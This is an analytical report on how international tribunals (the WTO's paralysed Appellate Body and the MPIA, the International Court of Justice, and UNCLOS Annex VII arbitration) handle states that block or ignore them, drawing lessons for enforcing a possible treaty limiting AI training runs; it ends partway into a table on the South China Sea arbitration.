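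On 24 November Brazil asked the DSB for a panel, and the United States objected. According to the WTO, the United States said that its investigations dealt with longstanding concerns and that it was still willing to talk. The objection blocked the panel that day, but the United States could block the request only once. Under the negative consensus rule in Article 6 of the Understanding, the DSB must establish the panel at the second meeting that has the request on its agenda unless every member, including Brazil, agrees not to.

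Defendants routinely use this single objection. On 22 May 2026, India blocked a Chinese request for a panel on solar cells, and the DSB set up the panel on 23 June, according to Kanth (2026), in *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks*. Brazil is expected to make its second request in mid-December, according to the Russian state broadcaster RT in *EE.UU. asesta un golpe a Brasil en la OMC por disputa arancelaria* (2026).

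The next steps are also hard to block, since the Director-General can appoint the panelists if necessary, and the panel could hear the case even if the United States refused to take part. The panel on the American tax credits issued its report about 16 months after it was created. At the same pace, a panel created in December 2026 would report around April 2028.

If the panel finds for Brazil, the United States could file a notice of appeal before the DSB adopts the report, and the case would stop there. Brazil would have a published finding that the duties were illegal, but no binding ruling and no WTO authorization to retaliate. The duties would have been in force for almost two years by then. Such a delay would be even worse under an AI treaty, because a government could finish a banned training run long before a panel ruled on it.

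Brazil could also retaliate under its own law. *The Unilateralization of Trade Governance* (2022), a guest post on a trade law blog, describes how Brazil and the EU changed their laws after 2019. Both can now retaliate based on a panel report if the losing government has appealed into the void and refuses any other way of finishing the case. This gives the losing government some reason to accept arbitration. But such retaliation is legally awkward because the Understanding requires the DSB's permission. The United States could bring a complaint against Brazil's retaliation, and Brazil could then block that case by appealing into the void.

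Such laws are more useful to the EU than to most countries. Naidu points out that a small economy cannot hurt a large one enough to change the larger one's policy, and may mainly hurt its own importers. The same was true of authorized retaliation when the Appellate Body still worked.

So far, Brazil has got more relief from an American court than from the WTO. It also complained in 2025 about earlier American tariffs imposed under emergency powers. On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court held those tariffs unlawful under American law, which ended a 40 per cent duty on Brazilian goods. The new duties under Section 301 followed five months later.

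### The MPIA

Some members have built a substitute for the Appellate Body, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), which has been in effect since 30 April 2020 (Choi 2023, *Three Years of the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement*). It rests on Article 25 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding, which lets the parties to a dispute agree to arbitrate. The negotiators of 1994 probably had simple, quick cases in mind, but nothing in the article prevents members from using it for appeals. The founders of the MPIA therefore needed neither an amendment nor a consensus in the DSB, and the United States could not block the arrangement.

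Members of the MPIA commit in advance to arbitrate appeals in their disputes with each other while the Appellate Body cannot sit. In each dispute they also sign an agreement setting out the procedure. A party that wants to appeal asks the panel to suspend its work just before the final report is due to circulate. The report then goes to three arbitrators, who should decide within 90 days. Their award binds both sides without a vote in the DSB, and the WTO's usual rules on compliance and retaliation apply to it.

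MPIA members nominate candidates for a standing pool of ten arbitrators and agree on the list by consensus. Three arbitrators from the pool hear each appeal. They are selected by the rotation method that the Appellate Body used, so the parties do not choose them and cannot delay the case by refusing to. Because the list requires consensus, one member could in theory block new arbitrators, which is how the Appellate Body lost its members. The risk is smaller under the MPIA because every member joined in order to have appeals.

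Thirty-four participants, counting the EU as one, issued a joint statement in March 2026, the WTO's *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026):

- Europe: the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom
- Asia and the Pacific: Australia, China, Hong Kong, Japan, Macao, Malaysia, New Zealand, Pakistan, the Philippines, Singapore and Vietnam
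- The Americas: Barbados, Brazil, Canada, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Guatemala, Mexico, Nicaragua, Paraguay, Peru and Uruguay
- Africa: Benin

Counting the EU's 27 member states, the group includes 61 of the WTO's 166 members. In February, before the last three joined, the EU put the group's share of world trade at close to 60 per cent. The United States, India, Indonesia, South Korea and Turkey have not joined, and all five have appealed panel rulings to the defunct Appellate Body.

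Few cases have reached an award. The first appeal by arbitration took place outside the MPIA, under a similar agreement that Turkey and the EU made for a single case about medicines. In July 2022 the arbitrators ruled against Turkey's requirement that companies make certain drugs locally.

The first award under the MPIA itself came in December 2022, in an EU complaint about Colombia's anti-dumping duties on frozen fries. Colombia lost on most points, though the arbitrators took one American criticism of the Appellate Body seriously. According to Howse, they revived the rule that judges should defer to a national authority's reasonable reading of the Anti-Dumping Agreement. Colombia has been slow to comply. In February 2026, the EU told the DSB that the matter was still unresolved, but welcomed Colombia's efforts.

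In July 2025 arbitrators ruled for the EU in a case about Chinese court orders that stopped patent owners from suing in other countries. They overturned part of a panel report that had favoured China, and they gave China 90 days to comply. Outsiders cannot easily check compliance, because the policy was a pattern of court orders with no published rule that China could repeal. The EU has since asked for a panel on a related practice, in which Chinese courts set worldwide royalty rates for patents without both sides' consent.

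The MPIA may have more influence on cases that never reach its arbitrators. In July 2023 China allowed the DSB to adopt a panel ruling against its duties on Japanese steel. Japan had joined the MPIA a few months earlier, so China could have appealed only to arbitrators, who would have decided the case. In August China lost a case to the United States, which is not a member, and in September it blocked the ruling by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body. These cases fit the idea that governments accept rulings more readily when the other side has also promised to use arbitration for appeals. But two cases cannot prove much, and China may have cared less about the steel.

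The MPIA cannot help Brazil in DS646 unless the United States agrees to arbitrate. Members of an AI treaty could likewise set up their own tribunal if a great power disabled the official one, but their tribunal would have no authority over that power. In *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025) hope that all WTO members will eventually join the MPIA, and they expect the Appellate Body to stay closed for years.

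### Disputes before and after 2019

Governments file fewer complaints than they used to, and the decline began long before the Appellate Body stopped. *Busier than ever* (2018), a working paper from the Graduate Institute in Geneva, shows this earlier decline with figures for 1997 and 2017. MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026) reports the most recent numbers from the WTO's annual report.

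| Year | New complaints |
|---|---|
| 1997 | 50 |
| 2017 | 17 |
| 2020 | 5 |
| 2021 | 9 |
| 2022 | 8 |
| 2023 | 6 |
| 2024 | 10 |
| 2025 | 13 |

WTO members filed an average of 8.5 complaints a year from 2020 to 2025, half the number filed in 2017. Much of the recovery in 2025 came from complaints about the Trump administration's tariffs, of which there were six, according to *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019* (2026). The recovery may have been brief, because the WTO's sequential numbering suggests that Brazil's DS646, filed at the end of July 2026, was only the second complaint of that year.

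The missing tribunal is not the only reason for the decline. The pandemic disrupted 2020, and the number of complaints rises and falls with tariffs. One measure can also produce several complaints, as the American steel duties did. Nobody can count the cases that governments did not bring because they expected the loser to appeal into the void.

The fate of panel reports is a better measure. Panels issued nine reports in 2022, and the losing governments appealed at least six of them to an Appellate Body that had no members to hear the appeals. Indonesia did this in the nickel case and the United States in five others. The Dispute Settlement Body could therefore adopt at most three of the nine. A year with five American defeats is not typical, but before December 2019 no losing government could block a ruling this way. Governments appealed an average of 68 per cent of panel reports then, but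 those appeals ended in a binding decision.

Settlement rates are not a clear measure of how the loss of the Appellate Body affected disputes. The share of complaints that ended in a formal settlement was 20 per cent in the WTO's first five years but almost zero after 2014, so it could hardly fall further when the Appellate Body collapsed. Governments may also settle informally without telling the WTO.

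Compliance is even harder to compare. Under the older system, governments are usually estimated to have eventually obeyed about 90 per cent of rulings. Since 2019, governments have been able to block the rulings they least want to obey by appealing them, so the rulings that the DSB still adopts are probably easier to obey. A high rate of compliance with those rulings would be weak evidence that the system works well.

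Under the old system, too, some rulings went unimplemented for years. The DSB's agenda for 27 October 2026 listed eight rulings that governments had still not carried out, according to Trade β Blog's *Why is a top trade publication reporting on a months-old WTO meeting?* (2026). One concerns an American law that lets many bars and shops play broadcast music without paying for it. The United States lost that case in 2000, and by February 2026 its regular progress report had reached its 243rd addendum.

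### Tolerable or lost

Robert Howse, the New York University law professor who criticized the Appellate Body's rulings on dumping, argued in 2023 that the damage was messy but not catastrophic. Members kept bringing complaints even after it was clear that Biden would not lift the blockade. Although some Americans had hoped to be rid of the Appellate Body's old interpretations, panels continued to follow them and the parties seldom objected, so the law remained fairly predictable.

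Howse also warned against nostalgia for the Appellate Body years. The EU kept its restrictions on hormone-treated beef and its banana rules for years despite retaliation. Antigua won a case against the United States over internet gambling and received permission to suspend American intellectual property rights, but never found a way to use it. Most trade meanwhile continued under WTO tariffs and rules without litigation. Howse would accept a new appeals tribunal that the United States could use case by case, much as the International Court of Justice works without compulsory jurisdiction over most states.

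The EU, by contrast, says that the WTO has not guaranteed a binding and impartial resolution of disputes since 11 December 2019. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free trade, warns that without binding rulings China and other large traders will use their economic power to do as they wish, especially to smaller countries. Naidu sees the same danger but considers the United States its main source. Naidu also doubts that restoring the Appellate Body would be enough, since poorer countries could still not enforce rulings in their favour.

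Howse is more persuasive about the law than about the results. A complaint costs little to file and can put pressure on the other side or satisfy an industry at home, so steady filing does not prove that governments expect to win anything enforceable. There were also only six new complaints in 2023. Events in 2026 weakened Howse's observation that most trade follows WTO rules. In February the United States imposed a temporary 10 per cent surcharge on virtually all imports, and the duties on Brazil and dozens of other economies followed that summer.

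Two governments that have both joined the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), as Japan and China have, can still get a binding decision. Others can agree on arbitration for a single case. In June 2026 the EU announced such an agreement with Indonesia, which allows an appeal to arbitrators in their long dispute over palm oil. If the other government refuses every form of arbitration, a complainant can get only a reasoned finding by independent panellists. An MPIA member facing the United States is therefore in much the same position as it would have been under GATT, except that the respondent can no longer block the formation of a panel.

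### The reform talks of 2026

WTO ministers promised in June 2022 to have a working dispute system by 2024. Informal talks produced a long draft text but lost their coordinator, the Guatemalan diplomat Marco Molina, in February 2024, and a second coordinator could not complete them by the deadline. According to Trade β Blog's *WTO reform talks from 2022* (2026), no movement was reported on any part of dispute settlement between December 2024 and September 2026. Access for developing countries remained unsettled, although it was the one subject on which positions had come closer.

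WTO reform was the main subject of the ministers' conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems* (Lari-Williams, 2026) calls dispute settlement a "footnote" there. The four tracks of the general reform talks that followed cover decision-making, development, fair competition and the organization's foundations, but not dispute settlement. The DSB's chair, Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota of Brazil, started separate discussions on that in June. Trade β Blog titled its 2026 article on the wider process *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement*.

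Members have since held information sessions. The session on 27 October covered alternatives such as arbitration, as well as making panel reports final. The session on 24 November covered access for poorer countries. In October, the United States cautioned the chair against trying to summarize members' views in any future report.

On 24 November Colombia, speaking for 132 members, presented for the 102nd time the proposal to start filling the vacancies on the Appellate Body. The United States refused and rejected the argument that the tribunal should work normally while reform talks continue. More than 25 members then spoke in favour of the proposal, and several urged others to join the MPIA. The Appellate Body still had some judges when members first made the proposal in 2017, but all seven seats are now empty.

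Making panel reports final would stop governments from blocking them by appeal, without reviving the Appellate Body. The United States might prefer this to any other repair. But it would make American defeats binding again, and governments would lose the chance to have a panel's mistakes corrected. Changing the Dispute Settlement Understanding would require consensus, so the United States could block this too.

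In December 2025 Brazil proposed a first step that needs no amendment, asking members to make a political commitment not to appeal into the void. A government could make this commitment alone, but it would then have to accept rulings against it while other members could still block theirs by appealing. The EU's reform paper of January 2026 postponed dispute settlement until "the conditions are right". Naidu reads this as a way to hold back the Appellate Body's restoration until the EU gets what it wants on subsidies and decision-making.

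## The International Court of Justice and states that refuse it

No single government can keep a judge off the International Court of Justice (ICJ), so the United States could not have emptied the court by blocking appointments, as it did with the Appellate Body. The court's judgments also bind the parties without a vote by other governments. Powerful states have instead resisted the court by withholding or withdrawing consent to its jurisdiction and by ignoring its rulings. The United States withdrew its consent and ignored a ruling after Nicaragua sued it in 1984.

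### A bench that one state cannot empty

A candidate for the court needs an absolute majority in both the UN General Assembly (97 of 193 members) and the Security Council (8 of 15), which vote separately on the same day. The Council's permanent members have no veto or other privilege in these elections, as 尚 reported in *联合国新选出5名国际法院法官* (2026).

In the election of 3 November 2026, nine candidates stood for five seats, and four won majorities in both the General Assembly and the Security Council in the first round. For the fifth seat, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *The 2026 ICJ Election* (2026), Phoebe Okowa of Kenya had a majority in the Assembly but only six votes in the Council, while Marcelo Vázquez-Bermúdez of Ecuador had nine votes in the Council but only 73 in the Assembly, so neither had both majorities needed to take it. Three candidates withdrew after the second round, and Okowa won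 the seat in the third.

Permanent members can lose these elections. Britain had no judge from 2018 until this vote, and Russia lost its seat in the 2023 election.

The court's Statute also has rules for the situations that stopped the Appellate Body from functioning. Judges stay in office until they are replaced, and they finish the cases they have begun. If three electoral meetings leave a seat empty, the General Assembly and the Security Council can form a joint conference of six members to propose a name. If the conference fails too, the sitting judges fill the seat from among the candidates who received votes. The WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding has no equivalent rules.

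Resignations are therefore less dangerous to the ICJ than they were to the Appellate Body. When Hyun Chong Kim left the Appellate Body in 2017 to become a minister, his seat stayed empty. Nawaf Salam left the ICJ to become prime minister of Lebanon, and the UN elected Mahmoud Hmoud of Jordan to replace him in May 2025 (Xinhua, *5 jurists elected judges of Int'l Court of Justice*, 2026).

A government could still pressure individual judges. The United States has done this to the International Criminal Court, a separate court that tries individuals. In August 2026 it barred two more of that court's officials from entering the country and using the American financial system, according to the German broadcaster DW. Sanctions like these might frighten a judge or discourage good candidates, but they do not create a vacancy.

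### How a case reaches the court

States can consent to the court's jurisdiction by a special agreement after the dispute begins, by a standing declaration, or by joining a treaty with a compromissory clause, which sends disputes under the treaty to the court. Without any of these, a state can still file a case and invite the other side to accept jurisdiction. Mali did so in 2025 after Algeria shot down a Malian military drone. The court replied that the case could proceed only if Algeria agreed, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Court Says Mali Drone Case Can't Proceed without Algeria Accepting Jurisdiction*.

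If two states disagree about whether they have both consented to the court's jurisdiction, the court decides. Venezuela told the judges in May 2026 that it does not accept their jurisdiction over its border dispute with Guyana, according to Citizen Digital's *Venezuela tells Court it has no jurisdiction in dispute with Guyana*. The court had already ruled that it has jurisdiction, and the hearings on the merits ended on 11 May, according to CIL's *ICT Bulletin Issue 5* (2026). Venezuela's objection did not stop the case, but the hearings ended eight years after Guyana filed it in 2018.

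Compromissory clauses now bring in more cases than standing declarations do. *Prior Consent by States to the Jurisdiction of International Courts and Tribunals* (Vermeer and Akande, 2019) examines why. A typical clause is Article 22 of the 1965 convention on racial discrimination. If negotiation and the convention's own procedures fail to settle a dispute, it goes to the court "at the request of any of the parties to the dispute".

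A state can sue over a violation that did not harm it. In 2019 The Gambia sued Myanmar over its treatment of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2026) explains that the court allowed the case because every party to the Genocide Convention owes its duties to every other party. An AI treaty with a similar clause could work the same way. If a ban on superintelligence protects everyone, any party could sue over a secret training run without showing that the run had harmed it.

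Standing declarations are much less useful against the most powerful states. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only Britain has one in force. *China's Evolving Approach to International Dispute Settlement* (Moynihan, 2017) reports that France withdrew its declaration over the Nuclear Tests cases, which Australia and New Zealand had brought to stop French atomic tests in the Pacific. In June 1973 the court told France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on the two countries. France refused to appear and kept testing, then announced it would move the tests underground. The judges treated that announcement as a binding promise and closed the case in December 1974. Although France ignored the court, Australia and New Zealand got most of what they wanted, and the case is one of the closest precedents for a lawsuit over a dangerous technology.

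Other governments are keeping their declarations but narrowing them. Nicaragua complained to Germany on 2 February 2024 about German arms deliveries to Israel, and sued on 1 March. In October 2025 Germany amended its declaration so that a state must give six months' written notice before it files a case. Marquardt (2026), in *Necessitated Negotiations*, connects the change to Nicaragua's lawsuit and notes that Britain, Canada and Poland had already adopted similar clauses. A waiting period is reasonable for an old border dispute but could be disastrous for one about AI, because the complainant cannot ask for an emergency order until it has filed, and a developer may finish a training run in less than six months.

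### Nicaragua v. United States

In the early 1980s the United States armed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and helped to mine Nicaraguan harbours. Nicaragua sued on 9 April 1984, relying on both countries' standing declarations accepting the court's jurisdiction. Three days earlier, expecting the case, the United States had told the UN that its declaration no longer covered disputes with Central American states, with immediate effect. But it had promised in the declaration, made in 1946, to give six months' notice before ending it, and the court held it to that.

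States learned from this when they drafted later declarations. A Canadian declaration printed in Verdragenbank, for example, reserves the right to add or change exceptions with effect from the moment Canada notifies the UN.

The United States also argued that Nicaragua had never properly ratified its 1929 acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. Five of the sixteen judges rejected the declarations as a basis for the case. But a 1956 treaty of friendship between the two countries had a compromissory clause, and on 26 November 1984 the court held by fifteen votes to one that it could hear the case.

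On 18 January 1985 the United States announced that it would take no further part in Nicaragua's case against it. It said the dispute was political, and it would not risk its security by showing secret intelligence to a court that included judges from the Soviet bloc. In October it gave notice that it was ending its standing declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction, and complained that the Soviet Union had never made one. The complaint was fair, since a state that accepts the court's jurisdiction can be sued over matters on which rivals that refuse it cannot. The worry about intelligence would be at least as strong in an AI case, where the evidence might come from spies in a rival's laboratory.

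The case continued after the United States stopped taking part and withdrew its consent to the court's jurisdiction. Under its Statute, the court may decide a case without one of the parties if it is satisfied that it has jurisdiction and that the claim is well founded. The court also judges consent as of the day a case is filed, so a later withdrawal protects a state only from future cases. According to the court's summary, *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, the judges heard Nicaragua's arguments and five witnesses in September 1985. On 27 June 1986 they found that the United States had unlawfully used force and intervened in Nicaragua's affairs, and they ordered it to stop and to pay compensation.

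One American precaution did work. The 1946 declaration excluded disputes under multilateral treaties unless all the affected parties were before the court, so the judges could not apply the UN Charter. They relied instead on the 1956 treaty and on customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally. Customary law prohibits the use of force, but it does not limit training runs to 10²⁴ operations. That limit would exist only in an AI treaty, so a state with the same exception in its declaration could keep the treaty out of court almost completely.

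The United States then blocked the case at the last stage, compliance. Article 94 of the UN Charter lets the winner ask the Security Council to enforce a judgment. On 28 October 1986, eleven of the Council's fifteen members voted for a resolution calling for full compliance, three abstained, and the United States vetoed it. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes under Article 94. A few days later the General Assembly called for compliance by 94 votes to 3, but it could not compel it. Congress had meanwhile approved another $100 million for the contras.

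Nicaragua pursued compensation and filed its written claim in March 1988. A government friendlier to the United States took office in 1990 and dropped the case in September 1991, before the Court had fixed any compensation. The judgment against the United States still stands as a leading authority on the use of force, and its findings are public. If the United States had been able to block the case by refusing consent, Nicaragua would have had only its own accusations.

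### Leaving one clause at a time

After 1986 the United States could still be sued under treaties with clauses that gave the court jurisdiction, but it withdrew from several of those clauses when it lost or expected to lose. One was in an optional protocol to the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations. The convention requires authorities to tell arrested foreigners that they can contact their consulate. The United States had been the first country to sue under the protocol, when it brought a case against Iran over the hostage crisis in 1979.

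Mexico used the optional protocol to the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations to bring the Avena case, about Mexicans sentenced to death in American states. On 31 March 2004 the court ruled that the United States must review the cases of 51 prisoners whose consular rights it had violated. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply in February 2005, and about a week later the United States withdrew from the protocol. It stayed in the convention itself, so Americans arrested abroad kept their consular rights.

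Bush's instruction failed in 2008, when the US Supreme Court held that the ICJ's judgment was not enforceable in American courts without legislation and that the president could not impose it on the states. Texas executed one of the prisoners, José Medellín, that August. An AI treaty could face the same problem if an American company or state government went to court to resist an international ruling that the president wanted to obey. Drafters could require each party to pass a law giving effect to such rulings before the treaty takes effect for that party.

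The next withdrawals came in 2018. Iran had sued the United States under a 1955 treaty of friendship over sanctions that the first Trump administration had reimposed. The United States appeared before the court to deny that it had jurisdiction (The NEWS, *U.S. rejects authority of UN court in Iran sanctions row*, 2018). On 3 October the court ordered the United States to lift restrictions on humanitarian goods such as food and medicine. The same day the United States announced that it was ending the treaty. It also left the optional protocol on diplomatic relations, under which Palestine had just sued it over the American embassy in Jerusalem.

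The United States' withdrawal from the 1955 treaty also failed to stop an older, separate case about frozen Iranian assets. The court later held that the treaty did not protect $1.75 billion belonging to Iran's central bank. But it found that the United States had violated the rights of Iranian companies and owed compensation, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *ICJ Rejects Iran's Bid to Release Assets Frozen by US*.

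Drafters can make such exits easier or harder by where they put the clause on the court. If it is in a separate protocol, a state can leave the court and keep every other benefit of the treaty, as the United States did in 2005. If it is in the main text and the treaty forbids reservations, a state has to give up the whole treaty to leave the court. The second arrangement discourages leaving, but an angry government might then abandon the limits on AI, which would be far worse than losing the court.

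### Reservations by the great powers

When China joins a treaty, it usually opts out of clauses that send disputes to the court. Moynihan cites the conventions on racial discrimination and on discrimination against women as examples. In 2015 a Chinese Foreign Ministry official praised the court but insisted that all parties agree on how to settle a dispute, according to the South China Morning Post's *China wants peaceful settlement of disputes, says official*. China and Russia took the same position in a joint declaration in June 2016.

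Moynihan also found that China accepts judges more readily in trade and investment, where it needs the rules to protect its own interests, than on questions of sovereignty. Some of its senior lawyers suspect international courts of stretching their jurisdiction. The government would probably treat its largest data centres as a matter of sovereignty. It might still accept a tribunal for narrower disputes, such as those over access to chips that a treaty had promised.

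The Soviet Union used to make similar reservations. It dropped them for six human rights conventions in a letter of 28 February 1989 (Shevardnadze 1989, *Soviet Union Accepts Compulsory Jurisdiction of ICJ for Six Human Rights Conventions*). The six included the Genocide Convention and the convention on racial discrimination (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets to Abide by World Court in Rights Cases*). Russia inherited these commitments, and Ukraine has sued it under both conventions. China and the United States have kept their reservations to the clause in the Genocide Convention that gives the Court jurisdiction, so Ukraine could not have brought its case under that convention against either state.

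The clause covers only disputes about its own treaty, so Ukraine could not ask the court to rule on the invasion of February 2022 itself. It argued instead that Russia had falsely accused it of genocide and used the accusation as a pretext for war. *Allegations of Genocide under the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment*, a commentary on the case, calls this "transparent but understandable". In February 2024 the court held that it had no jurisdiction over the central claims about the use of force. A government that wanted to sue over AI without a suitable clause would have to reframe its complaint in much the same way.

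Most recently, a Russian law of December 2025 freed the country's courts from having to uphold the decisions of certain international bodies, including those whose jurisdiction does not rest on a treaty Russia has joined, according to The Moscow Times (2025). The ICJ's jurisdiction over Russia rests on treaties Russia has joined, so the law probably does not affect ICJ judgments.

### Emergency orders

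A full case takes years, but the court can order provisional measures, which protect the parties' rights until it gives judgment. The complainant must show that the court probably has jurisdiction, that the rights it claims are plausible, and that irreparable harm is imminent. Since the LaGrand judgment of 2001, the court has held that these orders are binding.

The Court can act very fast. On the evening of 2 March 1999, Germany asked for an order to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, and got one the next day. The Court took between two weeks and two and a half months to decide the other requests in the table, and it has taken longer in some other cases.

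| Case | Request | Order | Days | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicaragua v. United States | 9 April 1984 | 10 May 1984 | 31 | American support for the contras continued |
| Germany v. United States (LaGrand) | 2 March 1999 | 3 March 1999 | 1 | Arizona executed LaGrand the same day |
| The Gambia v. Myanmar | 11 November 2019 | 23 January 2020 | 73 | Attacks on the Rohingya continued |
| Ukraine v. Russia | 26 February 2022 | 16 March 2022 | 18 | Russia continued the war |
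| South Africa v. Israel, first order | 29 December 2023 | 26 January 2024 | 28 | Israel did not comply, according to Garay and colleagues |
| South Africa v. Israel, Rafah order | 10 May 2024 | 24 May 2024 | 14 | The same |

An order within three weeks could arrive before a large training run had finished. The court might tell the accused state to pause the run and preserve its chips and computer logs. Alexianu (2024) notes in *Why the ICJ's Provisional Measures Matter Even if Israel Doesn't Immediately Comply* that the court's first order against Israel similarly included a duty to preserve evidence. But the complainant would first need enough evidence to make the accusation plausible and a clause that gives the court jurisdiction.

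It is unclear how long these orders remain binding. Völkerrechtsblog's *When Does the Obligation to Comply with Provisional Measures End* argues that Russia's duty to suspend its military operations probably lapsed when the court later found that it lacked jurisdiction over the use of force. A state could therefore ignore an order for two years and then learn that it no longer applies.

The court has made it a little easier to see when a state defies an order. It can require the state to report on its compliance. A rule adopted on 17 December 2025, in effect since February 2026, makes these reports public, as *The ICJ's New Rules on Provisional Measures Reports* (2026) explains. In an AI case, a government would presumably ask to keep much of its report secret.

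### How often states obey

States obey most final judgments, though less often than they used to. In the figures that lawyers cite most, from Paulson's *Compliance With Final Judgments of the International Court of Justice Since 1987*, states appeared to comply fully with 80 per cent of decisions from 1946 to 1987 and 60 per cent from 1987 to 2004. Partial compliance explains some of the gap. The legal scholar Constanze Schulte, whom Garay and colleagues quote, found open and wilful defiance of a judgment in only four cases up to 2004, including Nicaragua's.

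States comply with the court's rulings most reliably in border disputes. *Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions on Territorial, River, and Maritime Issues* counts 29 rulings by the court and its predecessor up to May 2007. Both sides carried out 25 of them directly and three more after returning to court. The exception was the ruling in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over a dam on the Danube.

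These cases are a poor guide to AI disputes. Both sides in a border case often want the line settled, and states that appear willingly are more likely to obey the judgment. *Why Comply* (Jones 2014) lists a real need for a definitive solution among four factors that affect compliance, along with foreign pressure, domestic politics and the content of the judgment. A government that is secretly training a banned system has no such need, because it wants the system.

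Cases about force and security are a closer comparison for AI disputes, and states have a poor record of complying with the Court's decisions in them. The Nicaragua judgment did not stop the contra war, and none of the recent orders on Myanmar, Ukraine and Gaza stopped the fighting. According to *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads*, states have obeyed provisional measures, the Court's emergency orders, only about half the time since 2001, and the rate is falling. Most of the recent evidence concerns these orders, which governments receive in the middle of a conflict, so it may exaggerate how often they would defy a final judgment. But an AI dispute would probably need an emergency order too.

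The Security Council has never used its power to enforce the court's judgments. Sebutinde, a judge of the court, calls enforcement a political process and expects the Council to act only if a breach seriously threatens international peace. A secret attempt to build superintelligence might meet that test, but the United States, China or Russia could veto any action against itself.

Garay and colleagues propose to avoid the veto by treating compliance with the court's judgments as a duty owed to all states. Any government could then press the losing state to comply by taking countermeasures, which are acts that would normally break its own obligations, such as suspending a trade concession. They also suggest that states refuse to elect a disobedient government's nominees to the court. The Statute poses a difficulty because it makes a judgment binding only on the parties to the case. The proposal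 distinguishes between who must obey and who may complain, which is a plausible reading, but no court has adopted it. Small countries would also hesitate to punish the United States or China. An AI treaty could remove the legal doubt by listing the countermeasures that every party may take when a state ignores a judgment.

### Advisory opinions

Only states can be parties to cases before the court, so it cannot hear a dispute between a government and an AI agency as a case. But an advisory opinion could settle the legal question behind the dispute. For example, the agency could ask whether a cap on training counts operations on 8-bit numbers.

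The treaty could make the Court's advisory opinion binding, as the constitution of the International Labour Organization does for the opinions it requests, according to Garay and colleagues. If the UN General Assembly has not authorized the agency to request opinions, friendly governments could ask the Assembly, where no state has a veto, to request one itself.

The court is reluctant to decline a request, but it can, for instance if answering would in effect decide a dispute between two states without their consent. In 2017 the Assembly asked about the Chagos Islands, which Britain had separated from Mauritius before independence. Britain objected that this was a bilateral dispute it had never agreed to litigate. The court answered anyway, in February 2019, and said Britain should end its administration of the islands. Britain at first rejected the opinion, but in May 2025 it signed a treaty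 to hand over sovereignty. Because the opinion alone took twenty months, this route would suit a recurring question, such as how to count operations, much better than a dispute over a training run already under way.

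## Arbitration that goes ahead without the accused state

A state can stop an arbitration before it starts by refusing to choose its arbitrator. Annex VII of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) addresses this by letting an outside official appoint the missing arbitrators. China and Russia have both refused to take part in arbitrations under the annex.

### How Annex VII works

A state that joins UNCLOS accepts compulsory dispute settlement and cannot avoid it with a reservation. The 1958 treaties on the law of the sea had put compulsory settlement in an optional protocol. Only 37 states joined the protocol and none ever used it, according to Petrig (2026), in *Law of the Sea Arbitration*. UNCLOS now has 171 parties, including China and Russia but not the United States.

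The parties can choose between two courts and two kinds of arbitration. If the two sides in a dispute have not chosen the same procedure, the case goes to arbitration under Annex VII. Only 55 parties had made a choice by 2025, so most disputes go to Annex VII arbitration.

Suppose state A accuses state B of breaking the convention. A sends B a written notice of its claim and names one of five arbitrators. B has 30 days to name another. If it doesn't, A has two weeks to ask the president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, a standing court in Hamburg, to fill the seat. The two states have 60 days from the notice to agree on the other three arbitrators. If they fail, the president appoints those too, within 30 days of a request. The president's choices may not be nationals or residents of either country, or work for either government. Even if B never responds, A should have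 a full tribunal in about 104 days.

The arbitrators decide by majority and rule on their own jurisdiction. If B stays away, A can ask them to continue, but like the judges of the International Court of Justice, they must first satisfy themselves that the claim is well founded. Their award is final and needs no vote by governments.

Default appointment is routine in this system. Petrig counts 15 arbitrations under Annex VII. The president of the sea tribunal appointed arbitrators in nine of them, and the vice-president did so in one more, between Ukraine and Russia, because the president was a national of one of the two countries. Not all of these cases involved a boycott, since the president also appoints arbitrators when two willing governments cannot agree on names.

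### The Philippines against China

China claims most of the South China Sea, which its maps mark with a "nine-dash line". On 22 January 2013 the Philippines sent China a notice of arbitration. In 2006 China had used an option in UNCLOS to exclude disputes over sea boundaries and military activities from compulsory settlement. The Philippines therefore asked what rights to the surrounding sea the reefs and islands could give any state, and whether China had violated Philippine rights. It did not ask who owned the islands or where the boundary lay.

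China returned the notice four weeks later. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The South China Sea Arbitration Award of 12 July 2016* (2016), the Philippines named Rüdiger Wolfrum of Germany. China named nobody, so the president of the sea tribunal appointed Stanislaw Pawlak of Poland to its seat. The president also appointed Jean-Pierre Cot of France, Alfred Soons of the Netherlands and Thomas Mensah of Ghana, who presided. The final panel was in place on 21 June, 150 days after the notice. It took longer than 104 days because the first presiding arbitrator had stepped down and the president had to find a replacement.

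The president who made these appointments, Shunji Yanai, was Japanese. Chinese officials later used this to attack the tribunal, since Japan has its own island dispute with China. Annex VII disqualifies a president only for being a national of one of the parties. China could have limited Yanai's role by naming its own arbitrator and helping to choose the other three, but its objection shows why the choice of appointing official matters. A treaty between AI rivals would need an appointing official whom both sides found hard to call biased, with substitutes listed in advance.

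China refused to appear but argued its case in public. The tribunal treated a position paper that China published in December 2014 as a formal objection to jurisdiction and held a hearing on the objection in July 2015. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Renders Its Award* (2016) summarizes the arguments.

| China's objection | The tribunal's answer |
|---|---|
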